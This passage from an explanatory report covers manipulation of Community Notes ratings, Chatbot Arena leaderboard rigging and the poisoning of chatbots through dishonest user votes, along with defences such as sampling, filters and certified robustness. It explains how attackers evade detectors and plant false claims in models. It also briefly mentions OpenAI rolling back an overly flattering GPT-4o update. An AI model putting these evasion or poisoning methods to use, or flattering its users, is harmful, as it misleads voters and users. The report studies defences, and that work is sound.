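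The filters train the model on part of the data and use it to predict the labels in the rest. One removes individual labels that disagree with the predictions. Another removes everything from a user whose labels disagree too often. A third combines the two. The table shows the final model's error rate, compared with 4% without trolls. The last column is for "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly abusive messages and always mark them as safe.

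| Filter | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove every wrong label (a perfect filter) | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls because they tend to give wrong labels repeatedly. One odd label could be a mistake, but seven out of ten from the same user probably aren't. The filter found 83% of the wrong labels, although 46% of the labels it removed were correct. The model still improved a great deal, since losing a correct label usually does less harm than training on a wrong one.

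Against gaslight trolls, none of the filters worked better than no filtering, and those in the table made the results worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* has a similar advantage. If only attackers vote on answers about an invented animal called a wag, a filter has no honest votes on wags to compare with the attackers' votes.

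These experiments involved about twenty users at a time, and the trolls were simulated. But Ju and colleagues tested two methods on 527 messages from real conversations with the chatbot BlenderBot 3, and considering a user's other messages again helped to identify bad ones. This suggests that an operator should keep votes linked to accounts, even if it removes users' names. Manipulators could try to avoid detection by using each account only once or twice.

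### Lessons from rigged rankings

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) examines attackers who try harder to blend in on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose the better of two anonymous answers. An attacker can often guess which model wrote an answer from its wording. With the right questions, the researchers' software could identify the model more than 95% of the time.

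They then simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million real votes. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to appear, so casting those votes required asking about 206,000 questions. An account that asks hundreds of questions and votes on only 1.5% of them could look suspicious, even if each vote seems reasonable.

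The researchers also designed a statistical test for abnormal voters. It calculates how likely a user's sequence of votes would be if they had ordinary preferences, then compares that likelihood with the same figure for many simulated honest users. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have votes at least as unusual.

The test caught attackers who always voted for their target and otherwise chose at random. It failed when attackers copied the public ranking in their other votes, because this made them look like everyone else. Huang and colleagues responded by adding noise to the public ranking so that it was slightly wrong. Attackers who copied it made mistakes that helped identify them, but the ranking also misled honest readers. Adding more noise increased both effects.

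Community Notes has the same weakness, since attackers can use X's public data to rate ordinary notes convincingly. Publishing slightly wrong data might help catch them. But outsiders could then no longer reproduce X's decisions exactly and would lose their best way of checking whether X applies its own rules.

### Ten innocent accounts for every guilty one

A test that wrongly flags only 1% of honest users can still flag mostly honest people. Suppose a system has a million contributors, of whom 1,000 are coordinated. The test would flag about 10,000 honest contributors and at most 1,000 coordinated ones. The total is realistic, since X reported about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025 (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, 2025). The number of coordinated accounts is invented because nobody knows the real one.

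A detector catches 95% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Coordinated | Not coordinated | Coordinated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Also flagged by a second, independent detector | About 900 | About 100 | 90% |

The detector flags more than ten honest accounts for every coordinated one, because honest accounts are far more common. For even half of the flagged accounts to be coordinated, it could wrongly flag only about one honest account in a thousand.

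The last row shows why it helps to combine different kinds of evidence, but that result depends on the two detectors making unrelated mistakes. An honest party supporter who rates the same notes as other supporters may also rate them at the same time, so a timing test could flag that person again. Independent evidence might come from a shared phone number or a leaked message.

Suspending everyone on the first list would be hard to justify and could damage the system. The 9,990 innocent accounts would probably include many committed partisans, and if most came from the side with fewer raters, the system would lose some of the people whose approval notes need.

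Lighter penalties make more sense when the evidence is this weak. Ignoring an account's rating on one note does little harm to an honest user, and the operator can reverse the decision. X is similarly cautious with bursts of ratings. According to its documentation from March 2025, they are one of several inputs to a model that predicts whether a note will lose its helpful status. If the model predicts that it will, X can wait up to 180 minutes for more ratings before showing the note, but it doesn't punish the raters.

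X set that model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that eventually keep their helpful status. A 60% false-alarm rate would be far too high for suspensions, but it is more reasonable for a delay of at most three hours. Even a delay that short can matter a great deal on election day.

An operator can also reduce the share of false accusations by checking groups of raters in which hostile accounts are more common. In the earlier example, eight of the 48 raters were hostile accounts that removed an accurate polling-place note. The same detector would flag, on average, 7.6 of those eight and 0.4 of the forty honest raters, so about 95% of its accusations would be right. It therefore makes sense to start with notes that are suspect for a separate reason, such as a public request for votes, before examining every contributor.

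### How much can outsiders check?

Researchers can look for manipulation without X's permission because the ratings are public. They can test whether accounts repeatedly rate the same notes, whether hostile ratings follow an appeal, and how scores change when suspicious accounts' ratings are excluded. According to BetaNews, X contrasted its May 2025 update with systems that use private data or "shadow ban" people by hiding their contributions without telling them. Outsiders can check a method more easily if it uses only public data, but attackers can also use that data to test whether they would be detected.

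Researchers can also look for the effects of an attack without identifying the attackers. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* points out that a large campaign against one side's notes should reduce how many of them appear, but that attacks on all helpful notes may be harder to spot without checking the quality of the notes that remain. A campaign as small as the one Indicator found in Britain, which targeted 84 posts, would barely change the totals.

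DDIA notes that the public data don't include a note's language, where contributors live or anything about who they are. The files are also so large that researchers often need paid cloud computing to analyse them. Since X closed free access to its data interface in 2023, researchers have had to look up posts one at a time to match them with the notes that correct them.

Contributors to X's Community Notes use pseudonyms, so even a clear pattern of unusual activity may not reveal who is responsible. The activity may also be harmless. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* found that the most active contributor was linked to the company Web3 Antivirus, which uses software to publish notes about cryptocurrency scams. A detector for unusual activity would probably flag this account, although warning people about scams is a legitimate use of the system.

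X can compare patterns in public data with information only it has, such as contributors' phone numbers. This could show that twelve accounts belong to one company, but it wouldn't reveal an agreement between twelve people with their own phones. Private messages would reveal one, so leaks and infiltrated chat groups remain useful.

When platforms keep their ratings private, outsiders have much less evidence. They can still search for public requests for votes, as the Tow Center's reporters did on Telegram, and compare the text of any visible notes. But without the ratings, they usually can't tell whether those requests changed a result.

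Votes on chatbot answers are even harder to investigate, because outsiders normally see neither the votes nor the training. They could ask a chatbot the same questions before and after each update, repeating each question because the answers vary. If it suddenly began to say that the city had closed half of its polling places, they would know that something had changed, but not whether manipulated votes were the cause.

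## How can the damage from manipulated feedback be limited?

An operator that can't identify manipulated ratings can still choose rules that make manipulation harder or less effective. X has introduced several such rules, most of which make it harder to publish false notes, but few help an accurate note that hostile raters are trying to hide.

### Asking people who didn't volunteer

X's newest safeguard is population sampling, which Selvam and colleagues developed in response to the attack they had simulated. X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note, through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed, and checks whether their ratings support the overall result. A marketing firm that directs all its accounts to rate a particular note can't choose which accounts X samples. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) had already recommended inviting raters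 for this reason, as election pollsters do.

Anyone can still rate any note, and X still calculates the ordinary helpfulness score from all the ratings. It also calculates a "sampled score" from the requested ratings alone, and blocks the note if all of these conditions hold:

- The note has at least eight requested ratings, including two from each side.
- The sampled score is 0.3 or less.
- The sampled score is more than 0.15 below the ordinary score.

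The earlier cost formula put the price of manipulating one note at $30.50, for ten ratings from ten accounts. If only a random 1% of users could influence each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten of them in the sample:

(10 × 100 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $3,000.50

The more realistic estimate of $230 would rise to about $23,000 for an attacker who starts without any accounts. That might deter a small company, but probably not a government.

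Selvam and colleagues use 1% only as an example. X's real rate is probably much lower, since 1% of 1.3 million contributors would be 13,000 people for every note. The attacker's share of the people who respond matters more. If an attacker had 1,000 accounts that answered every request, while honest contributors answered one in twenty, the attacker would supply about 1.5% of the requested ratings. In a sample of ten ratings, two or more would come from the attacker only about 1% of the time.

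The "Needs Your Help" feed could be a weak point. If attackers can find their target by opening the feed often enough, they are partly choosing what to rate, and the sample is no longer random.

The rule also has a gap because it requires both a low sampled score and a large difference. The table uses the same simplified arithmetic as before and assumes that the sampled raters are all honest and rate like the other honest raters.

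| False note | Sampled score | Ordinary score after the attack | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides dislike it | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.38 | Blocked |
| Both sides are lukewarm | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.14 | Shown |
| One side likes it (the false polling-place note) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | Shown |

An attacker who raises a note's score just past 0.40 can avoid the rule if the note's honest score is above about 0.25. That threshold is close to the median in Selvam and colleagues' data, and most of the vulnerable notes were above it. The rule therefore seems to mainly protect notes that were already hard to manipulate.

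Regularisation could change these results, because it lowers scores based on few ratings. If X applies its usual penalties to a sample of ten, the polling-place note's sampled score falls to about 0.23 and the rule blocks it. But the rule would also block an accurate note with forty ratings and 70% approval on both sides, because its sampled score would be 0.28 and its ordinary score 0.43.

Small samples also produce errors by chance. Even without penalties, a note that 70% of raters on each side like would fail about 6% of the time with eight requested ratings, four from each side. Selvam and colleagues don't report how many notes population sampling has blocked or how many of those were manipulated.

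The rule doesn't prevent suppression, because it can only block notes, not restore them. In the earlier example, eight hostile ratings lowered the accurate polling-place note's score from 0.48 to 0.39, while a random sample would still put it near 0.48. X could in principle restore notes whose sampled score is much higher than their ordinary score. But a difference of 0.09 is smaller than the typical chance variation in ten ratings, so X would need about a hundred requested ratings to detect it reliably.

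X can't collect that many for every note. According to the R Street Institute, the system already receives far more notes than its volunteers can evaluate. X could reserve large samples for notes on the most widely seen posts, where suppression does the most harm.

### Do people lie when their ratings count?

Sampling only helps if the people X asks rate honestly. Epstein and colleagues tested something similar by asking 984 Americans how much they trusted 30 news sites: ten mainstream, ten hyper-partisan and ten that mostly published made-up stories. They told half of the participants that the overall results would go to Facebook, so that more people would see content from trusted sites. These participants had a reason to overstate their trust in sites that favoured their side.

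For 60 of the sites, the researchers also had trust ratings from professional fact-checkers. The table shows the correlation between the participants' ratings and the fact-checkers' ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| | Not told about Facebook | Told about Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, with both parties weighted equally | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Democrats | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Republicans | 0.73 | 0.69 |

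None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Knowing about Facebook did make the ratings slightly more partisan (p = 0.035), though the researchers had not planned this analysis. Both sides exaggerated by about the same amount, so the effect cancelled out in the average.

Bias from the two sides might not cancel out on Community Notes, where a wider gap between them can hide a note. The study's participants also had little to gain from lying, since each was one of about a thousand people rating whole websites in a survey. A campaign volunteer rating a note on their own candidate's post has a much stronger motive. The study supports asking randomly chosen ordinary people, but it doesn't show that organised groups would behave the same way.

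The study also found that participants recognised only about 30% of the sites and distrusted nearly all the others, so a platform that used these ratings would penalise good but little-known outlets. Raters might be similarly unfair to an accurate note that cites a small local newspaper.

### X's other safeguards

X has several other checks that work without identifying a manipulator. They can all delay or block a note, but they can't get one shown after manipulated ratings have suppressed it.

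| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How a group could get around it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four "helpful" ratings from each side | Promotion by one side alone | Use accounts on both sides | Slower approval when one side has few raters |
| A second score without the most active 0.1% of raters | Using the same accounts on many notes | Use more accounts, each less often | Notes that depend on busy volunteers wait longer |
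| A delay of 30 to 180 minutes before a note appears | Quick bursts of approval | Add ratings throughout the delay | The post spreads uncorrected for longer |
| A stricter test if unexpected raters tag a note "incorrect" | Faked approval of a false note | Avoid notes whose natural supporters would spot the error | Some accurate notes stay hidden |

A note has to gather more ratings if it scores too low without those from the most active 0.1% of X's contributors, who would number about 1,300. This limits the power of very active accounts, but it probably also delays many good notes. When Nudo and colleagues deleted the ratings of ten people, about 3% of visible notes disappeared. They suggest that X could limit how much each person rates or give very active raters less weight. No one has published a test of either idea, and a strict limit might hurt honest volunteers more than a firm that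 can buy extra accounts.

The delay gives honest raters time to respond to a burst of approval. X ends a longer delay early if its model no longer predicts that the note will lose its "helpful" status. Since March 2025, the model has also used ratings on other notes on the same post. If raters often mark those notes as unnecessary, the model may predict that a new one will fail too.

A group protecting a false post could exploit this by marking every note on it as unnecessary. The group would gain at most three hours, because the final decision still depends on matrix factorization.

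We don't know how well the longer delay works. The 30.2% disappearance rate in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* comes from data that end in mid-2024, before the March 2025 update. Researchers could repeat the count on newer notes to see whether the rate has fallen.

The harm from delay is easier to estimate. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) found a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its visible note, although most views come in the first few hours. Of the widely seen false claims it examined about hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. Another three hours could remove much of the benefit of a fast note, though it makes little difference to one that is already a day late.

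According to Nudo and colleagues, the two-week lock on a note's status exists mainly to save computing power. It also protects notes from later attacks, but if a group has kept an accurate note hidden until the lock takes effect, the note stays hidden permanently.

The "incorrect" tag is the closest raters come to judging whether a note is true. X estimates how likely each rater is to tag a note this way, based partly on their viewpoint. If many raters who would normally approve of the note tag it as incorrect, X raises the score the note needs to be shown or blocks it completely. A few honest raters at +0.5 who had checked the city's list could therefore have a large effect on the false polling-place note.

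A group could also use the tag to suppress accurate notes. If its accounts looked like natural supporters of an accurate note, their "incorrect" tags would be especially surprising and might count for more. X's documentation doesn't report how often the rule stops false notes or blocks accurate ones.

In February 2025, X added another rule for rejecting notes, and this one requires agreement from both sides. A note is rated "not helpful" if at least three raters on each side have rated it, neither side's average rating is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is no higher than 0.3. A group on one side can't trigger this rule alone, but it can still keep a note hidden by preventing a verdict, because the public doesn't see notes without one.

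### Making it harder to take part

Stricter account checks could raise the price of accounts, the most expensive part of an attack. X already requires a six-month-old account, a verified phone number and a clean record of following its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). In the cost formula, raising the price of an account from $3 to $30 increases the total from $30.50 to $300.50. Making each rating take ten times as long instead, perhaps by adding puzzles that are hard for bots, would increase the total only to $35.

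Account checks work best against one person with many accounts. They wouldn't stop the followers of Shadow of Ezra, or party volunteers, who can each use their own account and phone.

They also discourage honest people, as Selvam and colleagues acknowledge. This is a concern because participation has been roughly flat for two years, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. Losing honest raters could even make manipulation easier. In the earlier example, removing a note with forty raters took eight hostile ratings. With twenty raters, it would take about four.

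X could also require more ratings or a helpfulness score above 0.40. Either change would make false notes harder to publish, but accurate notes would appear later or not at all.

The algorithm could also place raters along several lines of disagreement instead of one, which would make convincing fake viewpoints harder to construct. Selvam and colleagues warn that some of the new lines might reflect writing style or humour. The algorithm could then treat agreement between people with different senses of humour as agreement across a political divide.

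The Oversight Board goes further and recommends that Meta not introduce community notes before or during major elections if the company finds that its safeguards can't control the risks. This would prevent manipulation of the notes but leave voters without them when false claims are likely to matter most.

### Combining the crowd with professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers already help Community Notes indirectly, because some notes cite their work. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) analysed 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes with "helpful" status and 1% among those with "not helpful" status. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were twice as likely as other notes to cite a fact-check.

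Citing a fact-check may also speed up agreement. A study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, cited by de la Fuente and colleagues, found that notes with such links appeared 90 minutes earlier on average. Maldita has an interest in this result, and professional fact-checkers may simply choose claims that are easier to settle.

de la Fuente and colleagues recommend combining crowds and experts, and experts could help most with suppression. They could review notes that have plenty of ratings but no agreement, when public records can settle the dispute. In the Los Angeles case, one careful review of the county's records could have supported all 51 corrections. Experts can't check millions of notes, but they may not need to.

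Deciding what happens after the review is difficult. If X published a note because an expert approved it, hostile raters could no longer block it, but people might trust the system less. De la Fuente and colleagues estimate that about half of published notes concern "soft news", such as culture and lifestyle. They suspect that people trust notes partly because notes rarely cover controversial subjects.

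X could instead show the expert's evidence to a new random sample of contributors and let them decide. A hostile group would have little influence over the sample, and the expert could not publish anything. This would take time, and sincere partisans might still reject the evidence. X could test this proposal on a few hundred deadlocked notes.

Any combination also depends on fact-checkers continuing to operate. Borenstein and colleagues warn that Meta's decision to end its partnerships with American fact-checkers threatens their funding. If these organisations do less work, note writers will have fewer reliable sources to cite.

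### Protecting models that learn from votes

The effect of dishonest votes is hard to undo once a model has learned from them, so it is worth limiting their influence before training. Most of the measures in the table are proposals that researchers have not yet tested on a fact-checking model.

| Measure | What it makes harder | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit each user's votes | One person casting hundreds of votes | The attacker can add accounts | Proposal |
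| Train on a random sample of votes | Manipulation by a small group | The model learns less from honest users | Proposal |
| Ask experts to review factual changes | Teaching the model a false claim | Slow and expensive | Proposal |
| Test disputed claims before release | Releasing a damaged model | Testers may not think of the right claim | Proposal |
| Return to an earlier model | Long-lasting damage | Someone has to notice the problem | OpenAI did this in 2025 |
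| Certified robustness | Any attack within stated limits | Works only for simple models so far | Proofs and experiments |

Limits on individual users would help only a little. If each person could vote only once on each subject, an attacker would need a hundred accounts to cast the hundred votes that were enough in one of the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. At $3 each, those accounts would cost $300.

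Random sampling may be more effective. If the number of dishonest votes matters more than their share, as those experiments suggest, a company could protect its model by training on fewer votes. If it collected ten million votes and trained on a random 100,000, an attacker who cast a hundred votes would get only one into the training data on average. Getting a hundred in would take about 10,000 votes. The company would lose some useful feedback but would still have plenty on common subjects.

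Expert review becomes more practical if the company first asks the old and new models the same factual questions, then sends experts only the answers that changed. If each model answers each question fifty times, a rise in false answers from 10% to 30% would usually be noticeable.

Choosing the questions is harder. General tests are not enough, since the attack by Hillel and colleagues barely changed their model's score on a general-knowledge test. The company could use the votes to choose topics. If many new accounts suddenly vote on answers about polling places, it should test the model on that topic before releasing it.

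If the company releases a bad model anyway, it can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after its overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Users noticed that problem quickly because it affected many conversations, but they might not notice a single false claim about one city's polling places for months. The company would also have to remove the dishonest votes before training again, or the next version could learn the same false claims.

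### How much can a mathematical guarantee cover?

A guarantee would be more reassuring than tests, because an attacker may do something nobody tested. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate a "certificate", a proven upper limit on the average damage an attacker can do to a model.

Earlier certificates hold only if the attacker changes the training data before training starts. Bose and colleagues allow the attacker to watch the model after every update and use what it sees to choose the next dishonest example. This setting is closer to that of a chatbot that keeps learning from its users. They assume that each new example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, and that there is a limit on how extreme any single example can be.

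The proof uses a function, λ, that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. For any choice of this function:

average damage ≤ the largest possible value of (damage now + expected λ after the next update − λ now)

Suppose the quantity in brackets can never exceed 0.2, whatever state the model is in and whatever the attacker does. Some updates may still do more than 0.2 damage, but only if λ is expected to fall. In the long run, λ's rises and falls average out to zero, so the average damage can't exceed 0.2. Bose and colleagues search for the λ that gives the lowest limit. They then use the certificates to choose training settings that balance accuracy against protection.

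The researchers calculated certificates for attackers who supply 1% to 5% of the data. In one set of experiments, they trained simple models to tell two kinds of images apart, such as handwritten 1s and 7s. All three kinds of attack they tried did less damage than the certificates allowed.

They also trained a simple reward model on ratings of how helpful and correct chatbot answers were. An existing language model, BERT, converted each answer into a list of numbers, and the reward model learned only how much weight to give each number. Some training settings capped the damage at a much lower level than others.

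This is useful progress, but it doesn't yet protect a modern chatbot. The certificates cover only linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and estimates of an average. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind chatbots, to future work. The attack by Hillel and colleagues succeeded with about 1% of the data, which is well within the range that Bose and colleagues covered, but the certificates don't apply to the type of model it targeted.

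Even a certificate for a large chatbot might not protect one particular fact. In the image experiments, damage meant worse performance across ordinary examples. If only one question in 10,000 concerns the city's polling places, a model could answer all of those questions wrongly with almost no effect on its average performance. The method can also certify performance on a narrower set of questions, but the company would have to know which questions needed protection.

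### Should the code and ratings stay public?

X's public code and ratings help attackers plan, mainly by letting them cheaply train a model to predict notes' scores. X's developer terms forbid outsiders from training models on the text of notes, but a group already breaking X's rules on manipulation is unlikely to follow those terms.

Closing the data would make such a prediction model more expensive to build, but attackers would still spend the most on accounts. They could also do without the model. The disagreement that the algorithm measures mostly follows party politics, so a person who knows how partisans usually vote could imitate one fairly well. Keeping the data secret would therefore make attacks less precise but probably wouldn't prevent them.

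Keeping code and ratings secret would do much more harm to outside research. Selvam and colleagues, Nudo and colleagues, and *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* all relied on X's public code or ratings. TikTok's and Meta's systems may be safer than X's, but outsiders have no good way to check.

Some safeguards work without secrecy. For example, attackers can read the code for population sampling and still not know whom X will ask. Fixed cutoffs are easier to exploit, since an attacker who knows that a difference of 0.15 is acceptable can aim for 0.14. X could vary these cutoffs at random and publish the values later so that outsiders could still check its decisions.

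X already compromises by waiting 48 hours to publish ratings. If it waited two weeks, attackers couldn't see how their target was being rated until its status was final. But journalists who suspected manipulation in the last days before an election couldn't examine the ratings until after the vote.
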